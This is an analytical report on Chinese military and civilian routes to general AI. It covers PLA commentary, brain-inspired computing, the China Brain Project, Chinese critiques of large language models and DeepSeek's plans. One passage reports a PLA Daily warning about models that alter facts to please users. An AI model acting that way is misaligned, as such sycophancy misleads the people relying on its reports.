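PLA Daily published a commentary in late April 2026 on the lessons of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, nine years after PLA writers had drawn their lesson about AI from a board game. It said AI had for the first time taken part in the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing results, according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary called this a "turning point" and AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare, and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster.

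Despite its more ambitious language, it recommended that the PLA concentrate on situational awareness, including "active early warning" systems that identify and track targets, raise alarms and predict the enemy's intentions. Wang and colleagues think today's AI is well suited to such work. They are more doubtful about tactical decisions because existing systems lack a robust "world model", an internal picture of how actions cause results, which they say these decisions may need.

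The commentary is good evidence of what the newspaper wants the PLA to do, but weaker evidence about AI, because PLA writers were judging foreign systems from outside. Two well-equipped attackers may also get results that an army with less combat data could not. The newspaper soon warned that models that alter facts to please their users pose a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*).

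### Does any of this work aim at general AI?

Most of these projects begin with a general model and make it more specialised. For example, *A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* adapts a small 通用型 (here meaning "general-purpose") model to pick out items such as names in intelligence texts. It trains the model further on examples of the task, lets it look up expert knowledge, and calls the result a "domain expert model". The staff agent was also specialised in this way, with training in beach landings.

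Some papers use words that could suggest general AI. *基于大模型技术的可视化作战实验系统构建* (2026), on a system for combat experiments, says that large models can improve the system's "generalization ability" and reveal "emerging" abilities. In machine learning, generalisation means handling cases that were not in the training data, so a system that copes with an unfamiliar landing has generalised even if it is useless for anything else. The emerging abilities are those of the simulated fighting force, whose parts can achieve things together that none could alone.

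A project aimed at general ability would test one system on many unrelated tasks, including some its makers had not prepared for. No such test has been reported for any of the systems described here. PLA researchers see even AI that can help run a whole battle as still distant, according to Nouwens (2025) in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. The newest work may not yet be public, because publication is slow. The journal received Qiu's paper in November 2024 and published it online in March 2026.

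The PLA may not need to build general AI to use it. Engineers who design a planning system around a company's model can later replace that model with a better one, although they would have to test the whole system again. If DeepSeek or another Chinese company developed a much more general model, military laboratories would already have software to connect to it.

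## What does the PLA want from brain-inspired AI?

Large models like DeepSeek's need powerful chips, and the United States restricts China's access to the best ones. Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) could reduce the need for these chips by copying features of the human brain, which runs on about 25 watts. Many Chinese scientists expect this research to lead to general AI, and some senior officers have also had high hopes for it. The military engineers who build the hardware describe the more modest goal of letting small machines see and react on very little power.

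### How it differs from ordinary deep learning

"Brain-inspired AI" covers a wide range of work. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *China AI-Brain Research*, distinguish "weak" brain-inspired AI, which imitates what the brain can do by any method that works, from "strong" brain-inspired AI, which models how neurons do it. "Strong" here does not mean human-level intelligence. Tao and Chen (2016), both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, include both kinds in their definition, in which brain-inspired intelligence draws on neural mechanisms and human cognitive behaviour and combines hardware with software. A Chinese author who praises 类脑智能 (brain-inspired intelligence) could therefore mean a chip, a robot or a learning algorithm.

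In the networks behind chatbots, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Engineers train these networks by backpropagation, comparing the output with the right answer and sending the error back through every layer to correct the weights. In a spiking neural network, a neuron sends a brief pulse, or spike, only after it has received enough input. All spikes are alike, so the information lies in which neurons fire and when. Usually only a small share fire at once, which engineers call "sparse" activity.

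Spiking networks can also learn through local rules, which adjust a connection based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins, for example by strengthening it when one regularly fires just before the other. A chip could do this during a mission without storing the activity of the whole network. But unlike backpropagation, a purely local rule doesn't use information about whether the network's final answer was right. Experts at a Chinese forum, whose conclusions appear in *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science* (2026), nevertheless recommended local learning to reduce AI's dependence on backpropagation.

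The hardware is different too. An ordinary computer keeps data in memory and moves it to a processor, which takes time and energy. Chip designers call the resulting limits the "memory wall" and the "power wall". *Advances and Trends in Neuromorphic Computing Chips* (2025), a review of Chinese work, also uses these terms. Chen, Xu and colleagues explain in *A New Era in Computing* that neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on nervous systems, combine memory with processing and compute only when a spike arrives.

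### One spiking neuron, with numbers

The usual model of a spiking neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It accumulates charge from incoming spikes, loses some of that charge over time, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The following numbers are invented for illustration. At each time step the neuron keeps 80 percent of its charge *V*, and an incoming spike adds 0.5:

*V*(now) = 0.8 × *V*(one step earlier) + 0.5 × *s*

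Here *s* is 1 if a spike arrives and 0 if not. When *V* reaches 1, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. The table shows the charge when three spikes arrive one after another and when they arrive four steps apart.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at steps 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.22, fires | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spikes at steps 1, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

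When the spikes are spread out, the charge leaks away too quickly for the neuron to fire. Even if a spike arrived every four steps forever, the charge would never exceed 0.85. The neuron therefore fires for events that happen close together, such as an object moving across neighbouring pixels of a camera, but not for scattered noise.

To see the energy saving, suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, making a million connections. An ordinary network does about a million multiplications and additions for every image. If only 20 of the spiking neurons fire in a given step, the chip processes just 20,000 connections, and if none fire, it does almost no work. Because a spike is simply a 1, the chip adds the weight of each connection without multiplying.

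However, a spiking network usually takes several steps to reach an answer. Over ten steps, 20 active neurons per step would require 200,000 additions, a fifth of the ordinary network's total. With 100 active neurons per step, it would need a million, as many operations as the ordinary network, and the only savings would come from simpler arithmetic and moving less data. Spiking networks save the most when little is happening, as with a camera watching an empty road.

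This model also leaves out most of what real neurons do. Hannas and colleagues mention brain-wide rhythms, chemicals that act outside the connections between neurons, and heavy feedback from other regions. They quote an estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of a neuron's input comes from the preceding layer. A chip can therefore copy the brain's energy efficiency without coming close to its intelligence.

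### Brain-inspired AI, brain interfaces and "brain control"

Chinese officers often discuss brain-inspired AI alongside brain-computer interfaces and weapons, real or proposed, that target the brain. Brain-computer interfaces read electrical signals from the brain and may turn them into commands for a machine. In an October 2016 article in PLA Daily, Song, Liang and Yang (2016) described the military uses of brain science with the help of Tong Li, an associate professor at the PLA's Information Engineering University. They used four terms, two of which contain the same characters in reverse order.

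| Term | Literal meaning | What it involves | Example they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 仿脑 | Imitating the brain | Machines that work on the brain's principles | Intelligent weapons and robots |
| 脑控 | Control by the brain | People steering machines with brain signals | A drone and a robot at Tong's university |
| 超脑 | Surpassing the brain | Stimulating the brain to improve alertness or perception | An American project to keep soldiers awake |
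| 控脑 | Controlling the brain | Disrupting or directing a person's thinking | None |

Of the PLA's brain-related terms, only 仿脑 refers to brain-inspired AI. PLA writers also speak of 制脑权 ("brain supremacy" or "mental dominance"), which Tsuchiya's *Neuro Security* compares with the American idea of "mind wars". Zeng Huafeng and Shi Haiming of NUDT popularised the term in a 2014 book about war in the age of global media. They use it largely to mean influencing what people think, which doesn't require a machine that resembles a brain.

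News reports sometimes conflate brain-computer interfaces with brain-inspired AI. The Washington Times (2025) described Chinese research on interfaces that "augment human cognition" and then quoted Hannas on why larger language models alone would not produce AGI. The two fields are related, since engineers use AI to decode brain signals and both fields study the brain. But progress on an implant that lets a patient move a cursor doesn't show that anyone is closer to building an artificial mind.

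### What PLA authors hope to gain

Song, Liang and Yang predicted that imitating the brain would produce weapons with human powers of recognition, reasoning and judgement. They were evidently using these words loosely rather than describing general AI. They wrote that the United States, Russia and Japan already had highly intelligent robots of this type in service, but no army had a robot that could reason like a person in 2016.

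In 2017 Major General He Fuchu, a genomics specialist and then vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences, predicted that brain-like systems would bring "high-performance low-power computing, highly intelligent autonomous decision-making, active learning" (quoted in Kania, 2020). He expected the result to be highly autonomous combat forces. Of the officers quoted in *Minds at War*, Kania's survey of Chinese military writing on brain science and biotechnology, General He comes closest to presenting the brain as a route to general military AI, although he didn't say that such machines would match people at every task.

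Other officers had nearly the opposite aim of using brain science to keep people useful as combat became faster. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, said in 2017 that hybrid human-machine intelligence would be "the highest form of future intelligence". At NUDT, Hu Dewen, whose team had worked on brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years, wanted to combine the machine's performance with the person's intelligence, which assumes that the machine will not supply the intelligence itself. Wu Haitao, of the Academy of Military Sciences' medical institute, thought that networks linking people's brains would "inevitably surpass" weak AI, though he admitted that they were "far from mature".

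The phrase "military brain science" can therefore mislead anyone looking for AI projects. The main directions Kania lists for military cognitive neuroscience are monitoring the brain, influencing it, damaging it and improving its performance, none of which involves building an intelligent machine. Wu also co-wrote *Research progress in brain organoids in neural development and related diseases* (Yang, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a medical review of laboratory-grown tissue that imitates parts of the brain.

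Engineers give the clearest account of what brain-inspired computing might do for the PLA. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from NUDT, the Academy of Military Sciences and Tsinghua University, review the field in *Current status and future prospects of neuromorphic computing software and hardware ecosystem*. A defence laboratory grant helped pay for their work. They value neuromorphic computing because it responds to events, handles many operations in parallel and uses very little power. They review its use in edge vision (recognising images on the device instead of in a data centre), robot navigation, scientific computing and biological signal processing. Their abstract doesn't mention general AI.

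American interest is similar. Defense One's *Microchip breakthrough may reshape the future of AI* (2023) reported that a new IBM chip, loosely modelled on the brain, might help soldiers whose enemies can target electronic emissions, because drones and robots carrying it would not have to rely on a distant computer. Electronics360's *How neuromorphic processors are reshaping autonomous combat* (2026) describes the same kind of processor as useful for drones with limited batteries.

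How much these chips help depends on the machine. Suppose a small drone has a 50 watt-hour battery and its motors use 150 watts. Replacing a 15-watt processor with a 1-watt one would extend its flight from about 18 minutes to about 20. A hidden roadside sensor with the same battery has no motors, so the same change would extend its battery life from just over three hours to 50, ignoring the power its camera uses. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the chips would matter most in machines that stay still and monitor their surroundings.

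Learning from small amounts of data would also appeal to the PLA, which has few records of real combat. Civilian scientists make this argument more explicitly than the military authors do. Yang, Shen and colleagues say in *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* that deep learning copes badly with changing environments and limited resources, while the brain generalises quickly and adapts. Both abilities would help in war, especially against an enemy who changes tactics. Researchers still only hope that copying the brain will give AI these abilities, and lower power consumption is the better-established advantage.

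None of these PLA authors argues outright that copying the brain is the way to build general military AI. Rong and Hu's 2025 essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, never mentions the brain-inspired route. But the record consists of only a few articles and some quotations, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and several are known abroad only because Kania translated them. PLA Daily and the military journals have published far more, and an officer may well have made the argument there.

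### The China Brain Project

The state's main brain research programme is largely civilian. The government decided on a "China Brain Project" (中国脑计划) in 2013 and approved it in March 2016 as a 15-year effort. The Ministry of Science and Technology did not formally launch it until 2021, according to Pu's *Initiate interdisciplinary brainstorming, promote cross-disciplinary integration in neuroscience*.

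Pu Muming, the neuroscientist who led the design of the China Brain Project, described it as having "two wings", brain science and the field where brain science meets AI. Pu, Xu and Tan (2016) had argued that understanding the brain would improve treatment of disease and help engineers move beyond traditional computer design. Xi Jinping gave much the same two reasons when he endorsed brain mapping in May 2016.

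How much of the project is about AI is open to dispute. Hannas and Chang quote a description of it as having "prioritized brain-inspired AI over other approaches". The draft call for proposals for 2020 suggests a broader programme. It has five areas:

- how the brain produces cognition
- the causes and treatment of major brain diseases
- brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces
- the development of children's and adolescents' brains
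- shared research platforms

One area covers both AI and interfaces, and the first topic on the list is how nerve cells form, specialise and age. The list doesn't show how much money each topic received, so computing could still have a large share of the budget. But counting the whole project as AI research, let alone as an AGI programme, would be a mistake.

Kania found signs that the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission had started a military brain science project alongside the civilian one. Wu Shengxi, a professor at the Fourth Military Medical University, worked on both, but his research on how circuits in the nervous system change is only distantly related to neuromorphic chips.

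### What CSET found in 2020

Hannas and colleagues carried out the most systematic Western study of this research. They examined Chinese policy documents, scientific papers, and the institutes and people involved, and surveyed Chinese scientists. They covered brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces together because Chinese scientists treat the three as parts of one field.

The team concluded that the national effort was genuine and that its scientists were working on the same problems as researchers elsewhere, such as how AI can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They thought China's advantages included state commitment, a large supply of laboratory monkeys and skill at absorbing foreign technology. They saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough to AGI. Nearly all the Chinese scientists agreed that next-generation AI would need international agreements to keep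 it safe.

In 2021 Hannas and Chang, in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, drew on the study for an article in PRISM, a journal of the American National Defense University. It gives the most useful figures:

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese papers examined | 561 |
| Papers that matched one or more of the field's standard goals | 352 |
| Institutes with brain-related AI as their main work | 30 |
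| Surveyed AI scientists who expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI | 74% |
| Specialists in brain-inspired AI who expected this | 83% |

The survey is good evidence that many Chinese scientists connected the brain with general AI, though they weren't speaking for the armed forces. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because people who work on an approach usually expect it to succeed. It also doesn't show whether they thought brain-inspired AI was the only route, and they answered before ChatGPT made language models look much more promising.

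Hannas and Chang went further in their article. The 2017 plan aims to give China a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which suggested to them a familiar scenario from writing on AI safety, in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to improve the next generation until nobody can catch up. That reading is possible, but companies and ministries also talk about first-mover advantage in ordinary markets, so the phrase alone doesn't show that Chinese planners had runaway AI in mind.

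### Better chips, too little software

Some Chinese laboratories present their hardware as a step towards general AI. Tsinghua's Tianjic chip can run ordinary and spiking neural networks together, and in 2019 its designers described it in *Nature* as progress "towards artificial general intelligence". Their laboratory has since built a computer and programming tools around it, according to CBICR's *Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer*. The review of Zhejiang University's Darwin chips also presents neuromorphic computing as a route to energy-efficient general intelligence.

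In 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong. The university describes it as the first computer to use dedicated neuromorphic chips to run more than two billion neurons. That is a little over 2 percent of the 86 billion in a human brain, and each artificial neuron is much simpler than a real one. Neuron counts are also a poor measure of intelligence, because a brain's abilities depend on how its neurons connect. In 2020 the most extensive wiring map of any animal's brain covered about 25,000 neurons in a fly. Biologists have mapped more since then, but engineers can still build far larger networks than anyone knows how to wire.

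Experts at the Chinese forum of 2026 similarly agreed that the barriers between brain scientists, algorithm designers and computer engineers make it hard to turn discoveries about the brain into working AI. Gao and colleagues identify a more practical obstacle. Of the 500 leading publications from 2016 to 2026 that they analysed, more than 42 percent dealt mainly with hardware, while fewer than 5 percent dealt with the compilers and other software that connect the hardware to its uses. Designers have no shared instruction set, the list of basic commands that lets one program run on different chips. An engineer who writes a navigation program for one neuromorphic chip may therefore have to rewrite it for another.

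Gao and colleagues want the field to agree on such a standard. They also expect engineers to use large language models to help design the hardware.

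## Do Chinese scientists think large language models lead to general AI?

Most of the Chinese AI scientists in CSET's 2020 survey expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the debate has moved to whether large language models will lead there first. Most of the senior academics who have spoken about it doubt that language models alone can produce general AI, but few want to abandon them. The heads of China's language-model companies are more confident, although by 2026 they too thought the models lacked something important, above all the ability to keep learning.

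### CSET's study of the critics

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected public statements by leading scientists and then checked whether Chinese research papers expressed the same doubts. They searched CSET's database for papers published since 2021, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found about 35 papers there and another 43 through a web search. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a specialist picked out 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese work on the flaws that keep language models from becoming general.

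These numbers don't show how common the doubts are. The specialist chose the 24 papers because they dealt with flaws, and people who believe in a technology study its flaws too. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who founded its rival Moonshot AI, co-wrote one of the papers, on controlling what a language model writes. Judging by their titles, several others are about tuning models efficiently or adapting them to specialised fields. Only three have "brain-inspired" in the title. Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI and a well-known sceptic, is an author of at least six of the 24.

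The scientists' own statements are better evidence of what they think, but they date from 2022 to 2024, before much of the progress that now counts against those views.

### Learning from text alone

Several critics think general intelligence depends on acting in the world and seeing what happens, and that no amount of text can replace this. For example, a language model is trained on many descriptions of glasses breaking when they fall, but it has never dropped a glass.

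Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is a separate body from Zhu's BIGAI and has built large models itself. He described the abilities of language models as "static emergence based on big data", meaning that new abilities do appear, but from a fixed stock of material. He named three routes to general AI:

1. "Information models", which rely on large amounts of data and computing power, as language models do
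2. Embodied models, which learn by trial and error in an environment
3. Brain emulation, which copies how the brain works

Huang expected language models to go on improving as they grew, but he thought general AI would need all three routes together.

Tang also argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said that language models could not "truly understand the physical world". He proposed combining them with knowledge graphs and models based on physical laws. Pu Muming, who led the design of the China Brain Project, and Xu Bo of the Institute of Automation thought that giving language models a body and an environment would help them develop into general AI. All four proposed additions to language models.

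### Causes and cognitive architecture

Zhu was much harsher, comparing China's achievements with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. He said that making existing models larger could not produce general AI, partly because they cannot reason about causes or mathematics and have no "cognitive architecture", an organised set of parts such as memory, perception and goals that work together as a mind.

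An example with invented figures illustrates the point about causes. Suppose a system learns from reports of 200 battles, and commanders sent tanks mostly to the hardest ones.

| | Battles with tanks | Share lost | Battles without tanks | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard battles | 80 | 40% | 20 | 60% |
| Easy battles | 20 | 5% | 80 | 10% |
| All battles | 100 | 33% | 100 | 20% |

Tanks helped in both kinds of battle, but the army lost more often when it used them. A system that learns only which facts occur together would recommend fighting without tanks. A language model has an advantage because its training text includes explanations of this mistake. Researchers disagree about whether it can apply those explanations to a case that nobody has written about. In a 2023 paper, Zhu and his co-authors classed language models as "semantic" reasoners rather than "symbolic" ones, meaning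 that they depend more on the meanings of words than on abstract rules. Hannas and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the models' huge memory for text had hidden their weak reasoning.

Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation, went further than Zhu about what should replace language models. He said that people could build AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by copying the brain's structure and the laws of evolution. His team uses spiking networks. His statement is weaker evidence that language models will stall than it first appears, because it is about what kind of AI is good for people. A language model could outperform everyone at everything and still not meet that standard.

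### Data and power

Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed four flaws in language models: they use too much data and computing power, lose old skills when trained on new ones, reason poorly, and can't detect their own errors or identify the causes. Zhang Yaqin also criticized their low computational efficiency. Xu and Pu wanted biologically plausible learning rules to improve or replace backpropagation, which they thought took too much computation.

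This objection is compatible with a belief in scaling, the tendency of models to improve predictably as they grow. Suppose a model's error rate falls in proportion to *D*^(−0.1), where *D* is the amount of training data. The exponent is invented, but the formula has the general shape of such laws. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 21 percent, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much. The law continues to hold as data increases, but each further gain requires far more data than the last.

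Tang made this argument at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) gives an abridged English transcript. Tang said that developers might raise their training data from 30 terabytes to 100, spend one or two billion (the transcript gives no currency) and gain very little. He called scaling the "dumbest" way to make progress, though he planned to keep doing it. He also wanted researchers to measure how much intelligence they gained for each unit of investment.

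The main critics differ most in what they would do about language models.

| Scientist | Main objection | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | No causal reasoning or cognitive architecture | A different design |
| Zeng Yi | Not built like a brain | Brain-like spiking networks |
| Huang Tiejun | Learn from static data | Combine them with embodied and brain-inspired AI |
| Tang Jie | Scaling alone is no guarantee | Add memory, continual learning and several senses |
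| Zhang Yaqin | Inefficient, with no grasp of the physical world | Add physical models and knowledge graphs |

### The case for language models

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made the fullest Chinese case for large language models as a path to general AI. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023), he called them "probably a necessary step" towards AGI and said that they already showed early signs of it. CGTN (2025) quotes his reason, that "human thought could be a linguistic process" and that people who believe they are thinking may really be weaving language in their heads. If so, a machine that mastered language would also have mastered thought.

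That theory is doubtful, since some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve puzzles. But his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because people have written down so much of what they know that a machine might become generally capable through language even if the human brain works differently.

A transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, leaked that July, gives a fuller account of his views. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had vouched for the transcript. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it by late October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). The Chinese site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), which published the text, warned that speech-recognition software had produced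 it and an AI had tidied it up, without marking who was speaking. The general argument is therefore more reliable than any single phrase.

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng described progress in AI as a staircase. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, was the step for 2025, and agents that carry out tasks were the step for 2026. He expected continual learning next, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. He also saw no limit to scaling language models, according to The Low Down's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting* (2026).

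Liang disagrees most sharply with the academics about whether AI needs contact with the physical world before it can become general. Huang and Tang thought it does, while Liang thought AI that can improve itself would come first and later solve robotics. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he called world models, which predict the results of actions, "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. BAAI, by contrast, predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026.

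The speakers at AGI-Next, which nobody from DeepSeek attended, were more cautious than Liang but mostly shared his starting point. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that models for business customers were still improving through larger training runs and practice on real tasks, with no sign of slowing. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, thought more capable models would eventually produce agents that work alone for long periods, but he expected the hardest work, such as scientific experiments, to need robots. Yang Zhilin concentrated on making models learn more from each token and handle longer texts.

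### What the models still can't learn

By 2026 Tang and Liang both named continual learning as the main gap. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't get better with experience the way a new employee does. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction only while that conversation is in its input, or if other software saves a note and shows it again. Further training on the correction is possible, but it can damage skills the model already has, which is the forgetting that Zheng complained about.

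Liang said that nobody had found a method that really works, and that this was why agents remained limited. Lin was unimpressed by the existing substitutes. He said his team's memory software recalled past events, but that calling the user by name every time "doesn't actually make you seem very smart".

Yao thought that continual learning had already begun on a small scale, because companies were retraining their products on user data every few hours. He thought the problem was instead that nobody had agreed what success would look like. Researchers needed to decide which result would convince them that a system was learning by itself, such as making money by trading or solving an open scientific problem. Without that agreement, claims about continual learning are hard to check. Liang's staircase depends on this step, but he couldn't say when it would happen, and others might not recognise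 it when it does.

### Models that help to build their successors

Liang wanted each DeepSeek model to help build the next one faster, and he cared more about how useful the models were to his own researchers than to customers. He didn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thought progress might become "non-linear" as AI sped up AI research.

As with Rong and Hu's claim about weapons research, the speed depends on the work that AI cannot shorten. If a new version takes 12 months to build, and each version cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth, the tenth version would take about seven weeks and the first ten would take four and a half years in total. But if half of those 12 months goes on work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for robots to try things in the real world, the tenth version would still take almost seven months, and all ten would take more than seven years.

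Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, described a slower loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The results of its actions become a training signal that changes the model. Qian (2026) quotes this description in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* and finds similar ideas across Chinese companies and universities. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argued that AI can't surpass people by learning only from static data, because such data contains only what people have already expressed.

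Qian contrasts this embodied loop with the American plan to have AI write the code for better AI. The contrast is useful, but some Chinese laboratories also use AI to develop AI. Liang's plan is very close to the American one, and Qian notes that Zhipu treats coding agents as central. The Chinese company MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its newly committed code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system records how agents use tools, trains on those records, and discovered more than 100 new network designs in two days. Neither figure shows that AI is improving itself on its own. A programmer can accept code from a model while making all the important decisions, and the new designs may be no better than the old ones.

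### How the criticisms have fared

The objection about reasoning has weakened most. Hannas and colleagues mentioned the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a benchmark that tests whether a system can work out the rule behind a new puzzle from a few examples. People solved about 80 percent of the tasks and the best AI systems about 30 percent. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5 percent on the benchmark's first version.

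AI progressed just as quickly in mathematics. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The American organisation METR measures how well models handle long tasks by estimating how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It published its estimate for GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

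| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, first version | About 30% | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| METR's task length | 214 minutes (model of August 2025) | At least 16 hours (model of early 2026) |

The comparisons are rough, because Epoch AI corrected its problem set between the two scores and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The models are also American, but that matters little here because the critics objected to the method in general.

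These results make it much harder to maintain that language models cannot do mathematics or solve unfamiliar puzzles. Hannas and colleagues had argued that written chains of thought improved the models without supplying the missing "reasoning engine". Either the models have acquired something that does the same job, or general reasoning depends less on such an engine than the critics supposed. None of these tests isolates reasoning about causes, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

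Zhu could reply that he said only that making existing models *larger* would fail. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Tang gave an example from his company, Zhipu, whose GLM-4.5 model produced a buggy version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. His engineers then collected many programming environments in which software can check whether code works, and trained the model on them until it could write the game from a one-sentence prompt. The model was learning from the consequences of its actions, as Huang had wanted, though inside a computer. Zhu's claim about size is therefore easier to defend than his conclusion that the whole approach cannot reach general AI.

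The objection about the physical world has weakened less, because all three tests take place on a computer. Lin said in January 2026 that models could detect tiny details in a picture and still fail to tell left from right. He also pointed out that AlphaFold's success with proteins had not transformed drug development, because people still have to run the experiments.

Other objections stand for now. Liang himself said that continual learning remains unsolved. He acknowledged that DeepSeek's models still make things up, but thought better training could fix this and did not treat it as a priority. Costs also remain high, which is a bigger problem for Chinese laboratories than for American ones.

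Zhu's demand for a cognitive architecture is the hardest to test, because it concerns how a mind should be built and benchmarks measure only what a system can do. If models without such an architecture keep matching people at more and more tasks, the demand will start to look like an engineering preference.

### The shortage of computing power

Scientists may favour another route to general AI because they think language models are flawed, or because they can't get enough chips to build them. The two motives are easy to confuse because both lead scientists to praise AI that learns from little data.

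Chinese developers are short of computing power. In July 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the world's best, twice as much because their model designs were weaker and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently (translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*). By 2026 he thought that Chinese companies had a cost advantage, but they still lacked the chips. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he called computing power the biggest constraint. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录* (赵子坤, 2026), a digest of the same transcript, reports that DeepSeek has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and is 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the computing power.

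Lin thought that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's. He also said that American companies used much of theirs for research into the next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of Alibaba's. He gave a Chinese company a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within three to five years and called that estimate very optimistic.

Qian argues that these limits give Chinese developers a reason to adopt theories of AGI in which chips matter less. A theory built around robots favours China, which has the factories to make them and many places to use them, and its longer timetable would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up. Qian thinks this incentive developed alongside sincere beliefs. That seems right, but it's very hard to tell the two apart in any one person.

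Zhu founded BIGAI in 2020 on the premise that language models were a dead end, two years before the main American chip controls of October 2022, so a national shortage can't explain his original view, although more people may have listened to him because of it. But universities were already short of chips. Tang recalled that when industry had ten thousand advanced chips, a university had one or none. Professors in that position could not have trained a leading language model, whatever they thought of the method. Tang said that the gap had since shrunk to perhaps tenfold, and that many professors had begun to work on large models. This suggests that access to chips, and not only scientific judgment, had shaped what they chose to study.

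A motive of this kind doesn't make an argument wrong. A professor who turned to brain-inspired AI because he had no chips could still be right about language models, and Liang could be wrong about them even though he staked his company on them.

The shortage has affected how companies develop language models far more than whether they develop them. Liang liked research on continual learning partly because it needs ideas and few chips, and he compared it to a lucky dip that any employee can try. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data because high-quality annotation was too expensive to buy on the American scale. Later in the same meeting he said that money was not the obstacle and that the work just took time, so it is unclear from the transcript which constraint he considered more serious. According to 虎嗅, he said that DeepSeek had not reached the limits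 of scaling because it lacked the computing power, and that it would make its models as large as its resources allowed.

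## How is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence trying to build AGI?

Zhu Songchun objects that language models have no cognitive architecture, and his institute, BIGAI, is taking a different approach. Since 2020 its researchers have developed a simulated child that chooses its own tasks, a mathematical description of how an agent might do this, and a test for grading the result. They have published much more about the theory than about how well the child performs.

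### Founding, staff and money

Zhu finished his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and later directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He returned to China in 2020 to found BIGAI, with backing from Beijing's city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. On its website, BIGAI says it aims for a "unified theory" of AI that will lead to general agents "for lifting humanity". *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Zhu's team, also acknowledges funding from the National Key Research and Development Program.

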